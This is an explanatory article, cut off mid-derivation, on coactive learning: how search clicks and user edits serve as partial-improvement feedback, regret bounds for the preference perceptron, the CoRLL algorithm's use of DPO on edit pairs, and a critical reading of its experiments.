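# Thorsten Joachims and Coactive Learning: Training Language Models from Users' Edits

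## What is coactive learning, and where did it come from?

Coactive learning is a form of online machine learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it. In each round, the system proposes a response and the user returns a better one, though not necessarily the best. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to large language models. In one of its examples, a customer complains to a company, a model drafts a reply (y), and an employee either sends the draft unchanged or first fixes part of it, producing an edited response (ȳ). The employee edits the draft to answer the customer, not to train the model, but the edit is still evidence that the employee prefers ȳ to y for this complaint.

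A user's edit is evidence that the edited text, ȳ, is better than the system's draft, y, but not that ȳ is good. An employee in a hurry might correct the refund amount and leave two clumsy paragraphs alone. Standard supervised training, which teaches a system to reproduce its examples, would teach it the clumsy paragraphs too. Coactive learning relies only on the comparison between ȳ and y.

Thorsten Joachims, one of the paper's four authors, is a computer scientist who has been on Cornell University's faculty since 2001. He is the university's Vice Provost for AI Strategy, according to a local news report, *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026). He won the 2020 Innovation Award of SIGKDD, a professional society for data mining, partly for methods of eliciting reliable preferences from implicit feedback, according to SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview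 with Dr. Thorsten Joachims*. Coactive learning is a technical proposal about feedback and doesn't imply any view on the wider risks of AI.

### From clicks to edits

Implicit feedback is information about people's preferences that a system infers from what they do for their own purposes, such as clicking or editing. Web search produces a great deal of it. When Joachims interviewed at Cornell in 2001, search engines were just starting to collect click data, and he predicted that this would soon make the public aware of the privacy implications and then lead to regulation. He later told SIGKDD Explorations that his prediction was a few decades off.

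Clicks don't come with scores, so a learning system needs a way to interpret them. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, where they treated clicks as corrections. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. Moving the clicked pages to the top gives B, D, A, C, a ranking the user would presumably have preferred. It is probably not the best possible ranking, since there may be better pages the user never saw. The paper also gives the examples of a person who is offered one film but rents another after browsing, and a person who corrects a machine translation of a wiki page. The translation example involves learning from edits, and it came twelve years before the work on language models.

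The word "coactive" fits because the user and the system divide the work. Users know what they want but cannot search through every possible ranking or text to find it. The system can do that search, but it needs information from users about what they want.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from an earlier user study to test whether clicks yield better rankings. In that study, 16 undergraduates used Google to answer 10 questions, half of which asked for information and half for a particular page. People often reword a search that fails, so the researchers grouped each student's searches on one question into a chain, which averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks. They built the improved ranking by putting every page the student clicked in the chain above the results of the first query. Five human assessors then ranked the pages by relevance. The researchers used these rankings to score the original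 and improved lists with a standard measure that adds up the relevance of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions.

The improved ranking was better in about 60% of queries and worse in about 10%. In the other 30% or so, the two rankings scored the same, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the ranking unchanged. A learning system can detect those cases and skip them. Among the queries where quality changed, roughly six in seven improved. The researchers had also deliberately reversed Google's top ten results for about a third of the students and swapped the first two results for another third. Clicks gave accurate preferences in these conditions too, which matters for a system that starts out making poor proposals.

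The study was small, with sixteen undergraduates answering set questions. Assessors judged relevance in place of the students, so the study tested whether clicks agree with a general standard of quality, but not whether they capture one person's taste. The promoted pages could come from later, better-worded queries, so the students supplied search effort as well as judgement. That effort is a large part of what a user contributes in coactive learning, so its presence is not a flaw in the method.

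Other researchers soon applied the model outside search. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, studied experts who can make only small, local improvements to a proposed solution, and sought to minimize the expert's effort. Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015), in *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, adapted the model to translation and suggested that light corrections might work better than full ones because they are easier to get. In 2023, Joachims gave an invited talk titled *Learning from Pairwise Preferences: From Search Rankings to ChatBots*.

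By then, chatbot developers had their own way of using preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences, usually explicit preference labels, which are choices between two responses that people state for the purpose of training. When the system has produced both responses, the preference is called dueling feedback, named after the "dueling bandits" model, on which Joachims also worked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model. The pairs can come from any source, and CoRLL, the 2024 paper's algorithm, applies DPO to pairs that come from edits.

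Coactive learning differs from dueling feedback in that the user, rather than the model, produces the second response, by editing the first. If a model writes two poor replies to a complaint, a label can only show which is less poor, but an employee who edits one of them can add a sentence that the model would hardly ever have written. Tucker and colleagues describe this as the user guiding exploration. They also argue that labelling is extra work, whereas the employee was going to edit the reply anyway.

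### Measuring partial improvement

To say how fast a system learns from such feedback, one needs a measure of how far it falls short. Let R*(x, y) be the true reward, meaning how good response y is for the user in context x (a search query, say, or a complaint). The learner never observes this number. Let y* be the best possible response. Regret after T rounds is the average gap in true reward between the best response and the one that the system gave:

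Regret(T) = (1/T) Σ [R*(xₜ, y*ₜ) − R*(xₜ, yₜ)]

The sum runs over rounds t = 1 to T. The standard is demanding because the comparison is with the best response in every round, and the system receives only improvements of unknown size.

Those improvements need a measure as well. Feedback is strictly α-informative, for some α above 0 and at most 1, if it always closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best response:

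R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y) ≥ α [R*(x, y*) − R*(x, y)]

If the best reply to a complaint is worth 10, the draft 4 and the edited reply 5.5, the edit closes 1.5 of the 6-point gap, so α = 0.25. An employee who always rewrote the draft into the best reply would have α = 1.

Real people are less consistent than this, so the model includes slack, written ξ, which is the amount by which a particular piece of feedback falls short of being α-informative. If α is still 0.25 and the edit raises the reply only to 5, the gain is 1 instead of the required 1.5, so ξ = 0.5. If the employee introduces a mistake and the reply drops to 3, then ξ = 2.5. Slack is never negative in the 2012 paper, but Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) allow negative values in a longer journal version, *Coactive Learning*, so that an unusually good edit can offset a bad one.

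With enough slack, the definition fits any behaviour, even that of a user who makes every draft worse, so by itself it assumes nothing about people. The empirical question is how much slack is needed, and this depends on α, since the same behaviour can be described with a high α and a lot of slack or with a low α and little.

### The preference perceptron and its bound

The simplest coactive algorithm is the preference perceptron. It assumes that reward is linear: R*(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, or features, that describe the response in its context, and w* is a list of weights that express how much each feature matters to the user. The system can compute φ but does not know w*. It keeps its own estimate w, which starts at zero, and in each round presents the response that scores highest under that estimate. When the user returns ȳ, it updates:

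wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)

Features that the user's version has more of gain weight, and features that it has less of lose weight. The classic perceptron for classification has an update of much the same form but needs the correct answer y* in place of ȳ. The new one does not even need to know α, which appears only in the analysis. For this algorithm Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that

Regret(T) ≤ (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

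The first term is the average slack divided by α. In the second term, T is the number of rounds, ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's weight vector, and R is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector φ(x, y). This R is different from R*, which is a reward.

The proof starts from the fact that the system presented yₜ because no response scored higher under its current weights. The update therefore never has a positive inner product with those weights, and its length is at most 2R. The squared length of w can grow by at most 4R² per round, so the length of w is at most 2R√T after T rounds. The inner product of w with the user's true weights w* grows in each round by exactly the reward that the edit added. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the edits in T rounds can add at most 2R‖w*‖√T of reward in total. If each edit closes a fraction α of the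 gap, the gaps sum to at most that amount divided by α. Dividing by T gives the second term, which shrinks as T grows. Slack corrects for edits that close less of the gap.

If R = ‖w*‖ = 1, every reward lies between −1 and 1, and without slack the bound is 2/(α√T). It reaches 0.1 after 400 rounds when α = 1, but takes 6,400 rounds when α = 0.25, because the number of rounds needed grows with 1/α². An average slack of 0.05 at α = 0.25 adds 0.2 to the bound, and further rounds don't remove it. Anyone training a large model would want to update in batches, but updating once every k rounds multiplies the 2/(α√T) term by √k.

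These guarantees cover the worst case, and weak feedback may slow learning less in practice. Sokolov and colleagues simulated users who corrected French-to-English translations at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The simulated user went down a list of up to 1,000 candidate translations and returned the first that improved enough on the system's proposal. Regret fell towards its minimum at all three settings, and faster for higher α, but the difference between 0.1 and 1.0 was much smaller than tenfold. This may be partly because the first acceptable candidate often improved by more than the threshold required. The simulated users judged improvement by a known reward function, which only partly matched human translators' judgments. When the simulated feedback met the condition at α = 0.1 without slack, it was closer to a human's correction than the system's proposal was in 52% of cases and further away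 in 24%.

In general, no coactive algorithm can make average regret shrink faster than 1/√T. Shivaswamy and Joachims showed this with a problem in which each context has two possible responses and depends on a feature that no other context shares. Whatever the algorithm answers, some w* makes the other response the right one in every round, so the regret is 2/√T per round. This holds even with α = 1, and it equals the upper bound when R = ‖w*‖ = 1.

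The construction needs as many features as there are rounds, so that nothing learned in one round helps in the next. With a fixed number of features d, faster learning is possible, at least from perfect feedback. In *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, Sakaue (2026) proved that if the user always returns the best response, and both the weights and the feature vectors have length at most 1, total regret can stay of order √d however long the interaction lasts. Average regret then falls like 1/T. The proof does not cover feedback that is merely an improvement. However, Sakaue reports that Cai and colleagues (2026) bounded the total amount by which the system's proposals fall short of the user's responses, provided each response is at least as good as the proposal. For strictly α-informative feedback, dividing such a bound by α gives a bound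 on regret, as in the perceptron's proof.

The perceptron's bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters either, although R and ‖w*‖ may grow as features are added. This matters more for language models than for search, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, and a learner that had to try out alternatives itself would have far too many to explore. Tucker and colleagues note that it is easy to construct linear problems in which dueling feedback requires excessive exploration for this reason. But the perceptron also assumes that reward is linear in known features and that the system can find its own highest-scoring response. A search engine can do this by sorting pages by score, but a language model cannot compare every reply it might write. The 2024 paper therefore had to provide a regret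 bound for learners in general and an algorithm, CoRLL, that needs only a few sampled drafts.

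## How can a language model learn from edits that are only partial improvements?

The preference perceptron's bound holds only when reward is linear in known features. Tucker and colleagues kept the structure of the argument but let any learner that ranks pairs of responses take the perceptron's place. In round t the learner has a scoring function hₜ, which gives every possible response a number, and the system shows the user the response with the highest score. The learner's loss on a pair is the true reward of the response it scored lower, minus the true reward of the response it scored higher:

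Δₜ = R*(xₜ, ȳₜ) − R*(xₜ, yₜ) if hₜ(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ hₜ(xₜ, ȳₜ)

Δₜ = R*(xₜ, yₜ) − R*(xₜ, ȳₜ) otherwise

The loss is positive when the learner puts the worse response first and negative when it puts the better one first. Mistakes about two nearly equal responses add almost nothing to the loss.

Theorem 3.1 of the 2024 paper concerns a system that always shows its highest-scoring response and receives α-informative feedback with slack ξₜ. Its average regret is at most the learner's average loss plus the average slack, divided by α:

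Regret(T) ≤ (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + (1/(αT)) Σ Δₜ

The proof begins with the definition of α-informative feedback with slack:

R*(xₜ, ȳₜ) − R*(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α [R*(xₜ, y*ₜ) − R*(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ

Moving the slack to the other side and dividing by α gives a limit on the regret in one round:

R*(xₜ, y*ₜ) − R*(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ (1/α) [R*(xₜ, ȳₜ) − R*(xₜ, yₜ) + ξₜ]

The system chose yₜ because no response had a higher score, so yₜ scores at least as high as ȳₜ. The first case of the loss therefore applies, and Δₜ equals the user's improvement. Replacing the improvement with Δₜ and averaging over T rounds gives the theorem.

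Suppose edits raise the reward by 0.3 on average, the average slack is 0.1, and α = 0.25. Average regret is then at most (0.3 + 0.1)/0.25 = 1.6. If the drafts become so good that edits no longer raise the reward, but the average slack stays at 0.1, the bound falls only to 0.4, though actual regret may be lower.

### What the theorem leaves to the learner

Theorem 3.1 reduces the problem of achieving low regret to finding a learner whose total loss grows more slowly than T. The perceptron is one such learner, and substituting its loss into the theorem recovers the linear bound. Tucker and colleagues write that one cannot expect a similar closed-form result for deep networks.

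The requirement is also hard to meet. An ordinary classifier has some chance of ranking a new pair correctly, but this learner cannot rank a real improvement above the draft, because it chose the draft as its highest-scoring response. Its loss can shrink only if users find less to improve, so assuming that the loss grows slowly comes close to assuming that the drafts get better. The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. If the learner's score differences are always within ε of the true differences in reward, no edit can raise the reward of the highest-scoring draft by more than ε, and average regret is at most the sum of ε and the average slack, divided by α.

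Under stronger assumptions, learning from edits provably works. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes an online learner whose average regret falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret here is the amount users have to edit plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The learner imitates the edited responses, collects edits of its new drafts, and imitates those in turn, without making any comparisons.

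Repeated imitation converges because Misra and colleagues assume, among other things, that the user has a probability of at least γ of writing the best response, whatever the draft. If γ = 0.1, one round of perfect imitation leaves at most 90% of the distance to the ideal model, and 22 rounds leave less than 10%. Coactive learning does not need that assumption. For example, an employee who always fixes a quarter of what is wrong with a reply gives strictly α-informative feedback without ever writing the best reply. Misra and colleagues also prove a bound for DPO, but for a fixed batch of edits to drafts from one unchanging model.

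Slack also has to account for users who make no edits. Suppose a draft is 4 points short of the best reply and a busy employee sends it unchanged. The improvement is 0 and, with α = 0.25, the slack is 1. The round adds (0 + 1)/0.25 = 4 to the total, which is the whole gap. If the draft had been perfect, the employee would also have sent it unchanged, but the slack would have been 0. The system records the same thing in both cases, so the lack of an edit does not prove that the user was satisfied with the draft.

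Skipping unchanged responses in training, as Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed for clicks, avoids teaching the model a false lesson but does not remove the regret. Whether to skip them also matters for other methods, such as one Misra and colleagues discuss, which learns from the amount of editing as a cost. An "empty edit" then has a cost of zero, the best possible result.

### From preferences to a training objective

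An edit shows which of two texts the user prefers, but the loss in the theorem is an amount of reward. CoRLL connects the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference in reward:

P(ȳ preferred to y | x) = σ(R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two texts are equally good, the probability is 50%. A 1-point advantage raises it to 73%, and a 3-point advantage raises it to 95%. Wrong preferences are therefore possible under the model, and they are most likely between texts of similar quality. A learner can fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. This determines the scores only up to an added constant, which doesn't matter because the theorem's loss depends only on differences between scores.

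Bradley–Terry is a working assumption about edits. The formula describes someone choosing between two finished texts, whereas an editor writes one of them. Misra and colleagues worked out a condition under which edits fit the formula. For any texts A and B, the chance that a user given A turns it into B, divided by the chance that a user given B turns it into A, must equal an ideal model's probability of writing B divided by its probability of writing A. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write the edited reply as the draft, a user given the draft must turn it into the edited reply four times as often as a user given the edited reply turns it into the draft. A careful editor who never makes a reply worse would violate this condition. The derivation also takes every draft from the reference model, while CoRLL's drafts come from a model that keeps changing.

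Fitting scores to preferences and nothing else tends to ruin a language model's fluency. The usual remedy is a reference model π₀, a fixed copy of the starting model. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

average R*(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for texts like those it was trained on, and a model trained without the penalty may end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

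The best model under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R*(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response. The insight behind DPO is that nobody has to. Solving the equation for reward gives

R*(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

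The draft and the edit answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. DPO can therefore train the language model directly, by minimizing this loss for each pair:

−log σ(r(x, ȳ) − r(x, y)), where r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The quantity r is the implicit reward. It is positive when the trained model is more likely than the reference model to write the text, and negative when it is less likely.

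An example with only two possible replies shows what an update does. Suppose the reference model writes the draft with probability 0.8 and the edited version with probability 0.2, and β = 0.1. Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. A gradient step of size 10, large enough to make the change visible, raises the score from which the model computes the edit's probability by 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and lowers the draft's score by the same amount. The edit's probability rises to 0.40 and the loss falls to 0.644.

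The factor 0.5 in that product is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)), which gets smaller as the implicit rewards come to agree with the user. In a second step, the factor is 0.475 and the edit's probability reaches 0.64. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found in experiments that a version without this weighting could make the model's language degenerate.

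### The CoRLL loop

CoRLL puts these parts together in a loop:

1. The system receives a prompt, such as a complaint, and samples k responses from the current model.
2. It shows the user the sampled response with the highest implicit reward.
3. The user returns an edited response.
4. The system stores the pair and marks the edit as preferred.
5. It takes a DPO step from the current model, with the same reference model throughout.

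In practice, the last step happens once per batch, typically of 64 pairs, so the drafts in one batch may come from slightly different versions of the model.

The first step samples a response, although the theorem calls for the highest-scoring one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10²³⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens, too many to search. Sampling is a reasonable substitute because DPO training gives a larger boost in probability, relative to the reference model, to responses with higher implicit rewards. If β = 0.1 and one response has an implicit reward 0.2 higher than another, its probability has been multiplied by a number e² (about 7.4) times as large as the other's. Because this multiplies the reference model's probability, a good reply that the reference model almost never writes can remain rare.

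Choosing among several samples also offsets a side effect of the KL penalty. If the reference model writes two replies equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, a model trained perfectly with β = 0.1 still writes the worse one 27% of the time. If the system draws three replies and shows the one with the highest implicit reward, the user sees the worse reply only when all three draws produce it, which happens about 2% of the time. The 2024 experiments drew only one response per prompt from the larger models to save computation, so those models did not benefit from this selection.

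Tucker and colleagues describe the selection rule inconsistently. Their algorithm uses implicit reward, but their account of the smaller experiments refers to plain probability. These two measures can rank replies differently. After the first update in the two-reply example, the edit has the higher implicit reward, but the draft is still more probable (0.60 versus 0.40).

With sampling, a user may also return an edit that the model already scores above the draft. The model ranked this pair correctly, but its sample did not include the better text. Tucker and colleagues argue that such feedback is merely uninformative, and DPO's weighting does shrink the update. But the feedback also breaks the theorem's bound, because the second case of the loss now applies. An edit that adds 0.3 of reward gives the learner a loss of −0.3, even though the user still received a draft 0.3 worse than the edit.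 Total loss could then stay low while the system kept showing poor drafts. Repairing the bound requires adding twice the improvement from every such round to the learner's total loss. Drawing more samples addresses the underlying search failure.

### Which part of an edited text carries the signal

A language model writes one token at a time, and the log probability of a whole response is a sum with one term per token:

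log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the draft reads "We are sorry for the delay and will refund $40 within ten days", and the employee changes 40 to 45. Up to the dollar sign, both versions have the same tokens in the same context, so the trained model gives them the same terms in both versions, and so does the reference model. DPO subtracts the draft's sum from the edit's, so these terms cancel, and the training signal comes only from the first edited token and those after it. If the employee changes nothing, all the terms cancel and the pair has no effect on the model.

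The cancellation helps with partial edits. If the employee had left a clumsy opening unchanged, DPO would have treated it as neither good nor bad. An update can still change the opening indirectly, because all tokens share the model's parameters. The cancellation also depends on where the edit falls, so nothing cancels if an employee inserts a new greeting at the top.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived the same cancellation and stressed that it ends at the first difference between the two versions. The words "within ten days" are the same in both, but they follow different amounts, so their terms need not cancel. In their structured records, the tokens that determined whether an answer was right made up only about 20% of the text in one dataset and 13% in another, so much of an update can go to punctuation and field names. Free prose has less of this formatting, but a one-word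 correction near the start of a long letter raises the same problem.

They identify a second weakness, which arises because DPO relies on the difference between the log probabilities of the edit and the draft. If an update lowers the edit's log probability by 1 and the draft's by 3, the loss improves, but the model becomes about a third as likely to write the edit. The freed probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. To counter this, they add an ordinary supervised term for preferred tokens that the model gives low probability.

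### Learning from the difference between two flawed texts

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested whether comparisons between mediocre texts can improve a good model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on pairs of responses from weaker models. Supervised training on the better response of each pair lowered the model's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The gain from DPO is small, but the difference between the two methods supports coactive learning's reliance on comparisons.

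A simpler experiment by the same researchers shows that a model trained on partial improvements can overshoot. A smaller Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 section headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. The researchers also used DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. These pairs favored more headings but set no limit, and the average rose to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading.

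The reference model is supposed to prevent such excesses, but DPO only loosely keeps the trained model close to it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites a warning from Azar and colleagues that DPO can regularize too little and end up with deterministic answers. The loss −log σ(z) keeps falling as the gap z between the implicit rewards grows, even when the gap is already large. Edits make this worse because the edited text is always the preferred one in its pair. IPO, which CoRLL can use instead of DPO, has a squared loss that discourages very large gaps. Coactive learning can also correct such excesses, because a draft with 81 headings would go to a user, who would presumably delete most of them and so create pairs that favor fewer headings.

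Misra and colleagues compared supervised training on edits with DPO, using a language model to play the user. A "strong" user edited summaries to satisfy all of a list of preferences, while a "weak" user dealt with only some of them at a time. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on each user's edits and measured how much the strong user changed its new summaries, as a share of their length. Without training, the figure was about 0.95. After training on the weak user's partial edits, it was 0.93 with supervised training and 0.83 with DPO. After training on the strong user's edits, it fell to 0.54 with supervised training but rose to 1.08 with DPO, which was worse than no training. DPO-trained models also tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output.

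Adding the two losses gave 0.36 with partial edits and 0.21 with full ones, far better than either method alone. The combination was less reliable for emails, where DPO alone did better with partial edits (0.34 against 0.49). Treating an edit purely as a comparison is safer when users fix only part of a draft, but it can discard useful information when they fix nearly all of it.

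## Did simulated edits teach the models more than explicit preference labels?

CoRLL borrows its training step from DPO, which developers were already applying to explicit preference labels. Learning from edits and learning from labels therefore differ mainly in where the pairs come from:

| | Explicit labels (dueling feedback) | Edits (coactive feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the second response | The model | The user |
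| Who explores | The model, by random sampling | The user, by changing the draft |
| What the person's effort costs | Reading two texts and choosing, often for pay | Little beyond work the user was doing anyway |
| When the data exist | Whenever a developer can find labellers, even before release | Only where people edit the system's drafts |

Misra and colleagues add that paid labels usually need a quality check, whereas users have a reason to get their own text right. But a chatbot that answers customers directly produces no edits, so its developer may have to pay for labels. Tucker and colleagues note that real applications rarely offer a choice between the two kinds of feedback. They compare how much a model learns from each, but a company deciding which to collect would also have to weigh availability and cost.

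### A language model in place of the user

Tucker and colleagues considered interactive human feedback too expensive, so they simulated it with an expert model trained separately for each task. For the two larger tasks, they trained the experts with DPO on existing human preference labels, which covered about 123,000 posts for summarization and about 55,000 conversations for dialogue. The simulated edits therefore passed on knowledge that originally came from explicit labels. The experiments tested how well a second model could acquire that knowledge through each kind of feedback.

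The expert (π*) also defined the true reward, which was its implicit reward relative to the base model (π₀):

R*(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], with β = 0.1

The simulator used these scores to choose its feedback.

For "minimally informative" feedback, the expert wrote several responses (five in the larger experiments) and the simulator returned the lowest-scoring one that still beat the draft. If the draft scored 0.1 and the expert's responses scored −0.2, 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6, the learner would receive the one scoring 0.15. That response is only slightly better than the draft, but it is an entirely new text. The other strategy was closer to editing, because the expert rewrote the last 5 or 10 tokens of the draft for summaries and the last 10 or 20 for dialogue.

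Sometimes none of the expert's attempts was better than the draft. In the noise-free runs, the learner skipped that prompt, as if the user had left the draft alone. In the noisy runs, the simulator returned the expert's best attempt anyway, so the learner treated a worse text as the preferred one.

For dueling feedback, the current model wrote two responses, and the expert's reward determined without error which was better. Both kinds of feedback went through the same DPO training, so a difference in algorithms cannot explain the results.

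The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and the 13-billion-parameter version to give helpful replies in a conversation. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so the results come from an earlier generation of models.

### Better summaries, and perhaps better dialogue

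GPT-4 compared each of the larger trained models with its base model. It judged which response was better and, separately, which was more like the expert's. A score of 0.5 would mean training had made no difference.

| GPT-4's judgment | Coactive, noise-free | Coactive, noisy | Dueling, noise-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: better than base model's | 0.6735 | 0.6730 | 0.5595 |
| Summaries: more like expert's | 0.8530 | 0.8340 | 0.7505 |
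| Dialogue: better than base model's | 0.5875 | 0.5894 | 0.5440 |
| Dialogue: more like expert's | 0.9240 | 0.8745 | 0.8280 |

Minimally informative coactive feedback without noise beat dueling feedback by 11.4 percentage points on summaries and 4.35 points on dialogue. Even with noise, it beat error-free dueling feedback. That error-free baseline was generous to preference labels, because 20–40% of the preference pairs used in practice are wrong, according to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024).

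Each win rate averages 2,000 judgments, but these came from only 100 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses ten times in each order. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against counting repeated answers to the same question as independent observations. If all 2,000 judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error on each win rate would be about 2 points either way. If GPT-4 always gave the same verdict on a prompt, there would in effect be 100 observations, and the margin would be 9 or 10 points. The actual margin is between these, depending on how often GPT-4's verdicts on the same prompt differed.

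Both trained models answered the same prompts, so the most precise test uses the difference between their scores on each prompt. With 100 prompts, the 11.4-point gap on summaries is statistically significant if those differences have a standard deviation below about 0.58, which is likely. Even if GPT-4 always gave the same verdict when it repeated a judgment, a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' scores would keep the standard deviation that low. The dialogue gap is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 0.22, which would require the two models to score nearly alike on most prompts. The advantage on summaries is probably real, but the one on dialogue could easily be chance.

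These estimates may be optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard error bars are usually too narrow for small test sets and recommend other methods for those with fewer than a few hundred examples. The margins also leave out variation between training runs.

The 9.6-point gap in similarity on dialogue is larger than even the widest margin of error for that comparison, about 9 points. So the evidence that coactive feedback brought the dialogue model closer to the expert is stronger than the evidence that it made the model more helpful.

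GPT-4 is also an imperfect substitute for human readers. When Rafailov and colleagues simply asked it which summary was better, it chose longer and more repetitive summaries more often than people did. In one comparison it chose the DPO model's summaries 47% of the time, while people chose them 58% of the time. Tucker and colleagues asked a similarly simple question. Some of this bias should cancel out, since GPT-4 compared every trained model with the same base model, but a difference in length between the coactive and dueling summaries could still affect the gap.

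### Reward and distance from the base model

A second measure of learning is the expert's reward for responses that the models wrote during training. It rose in every coactive run, even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary of up to 50. Tucker and colleagues expect real edits to be more informative, because people tend to fix the worst words in a draft rather than the final ones. But the summarization models' average reward remained below zero, while the expert's own summaries averaged about 0.444.

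Rafailov and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, the distance from the base model that DPO's objective penalizes:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses y that π writes

If the KL divergence is 1, a response written by the trained model is typically e (about 2.7) times as likely to come from that model as from the base model. Of two models with the same reward, the one with the lower divergence reached it with less change from the base model. By this standard, minimally informative coactive feedback did much better than dueling feedback on both summaries and dialogue.

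However, the comparison says less about quality than it seems to, because the expert defines the reward. Substituting the formula for R* gives

average R* − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β KL(π ‖ π*)

The right-hand side depends only on the distance between the trained model and the expert. If two models are equally far from the base model, the one with the higher reward is by definition closer to the expert. The plots thus show that a model trained on the expert's text comes to resemble the expert faster than one that learns only which of its own drafts the expert would prefer. GPT-4's win rates are the more independent evidence, because GPT-4 was not used to define the reward.

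### Weak and wrong feedback

As the learner got better, the expert more often failed to improve its drafts. In the noisy runs, the share of wrong preferences eventually passed 35% on summaries and 45% on dialogue, yet the reward kept rising. The noise-free runs avoided these errors by skipping the prompts where the expert failed. The learning curves don't show the extra prompts this required, because they count comparisons rather than prompts. If the expert fails to improve 45% of drafts, the learner needs about 1.8 prompts for each usable comparison, while dueling feedback provides one comparison from every prompt.

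Tucker and colleagues used the film reviews to vary one condition at a time. The model saw the first 64 tokens of a review and wrote the next 64. They first trained an expert only on a sentiment classifier's scores, but this expert learned to append the same text to every review. They then added a preference for fluent text.

To vary the quality of feedback, the simulator drew 100 responses from the expert and chose a better or worse one according to a target value of α. CoRLL learned at all six settings, from 0.1 to 1.0, and learned faster from better feedback. At the lowest setting, it did about as well as dueling feedback. This fits better with the paper's conclusion, which says coactive learning "often" learns faster than conventional RLHF, than with its introduction, which claims an advantage on all tasks. The researchers point out that the true α was lower than their estimates, because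 the best of 100 samples usually falls short of the best possible response.

Another test varied k, the number of drafts from which the system picks the one to show. Raising k from 1 to 3 clearly helped, but raising it to 9 added little. The larger models used k = 1, so Tucker and colleagues conjecture that those models would have improved with more drafts.

In the final test, CoRLL still learned when about 40% of the preferences were deliberately made wrong. Training was more fragile when Gao and colleagues corrupted labels on pairs of a model's own responses, using the same summarization and helpful-dialogue datasets. DPO still improved the model somewhat with 45% of labels wrong, but once the error rate exceeded 40%, another 10 points of noise could cut the win rate by 20 to 30 points.

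Timing may explain part of this difference. Gao and colleagues kept the error rate constant, while errors in the coactive runs became common only as the model improved. The kind of error probably matters too. In every wrong coactive pair, the "preferred" text still came from the expert, and it was usually the expert's best attempt among those that scored below the draft, so the model could still learn the expert's style from it. The experiments did not test mistakes like an employee changing a correct refund amount to a wrong one.

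### How much came from the expert's text?

Every coactive pair, but no dueling pair, contained text from a better model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that that text matters more than the comparison itself. It analyses a setting where good preferred responses stay fixed and the current model generates the rejected ones. For small β, DPO is then almost equivalent to supervised training on the preferred responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

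The reason lies in the form of DPO's update. Early in training, when the implicit rewards of the two texts are still close, each pair moves the model's parameters by roughly β/2 times

∇ log π(ȳ|x) − ∇ log π(y|x)

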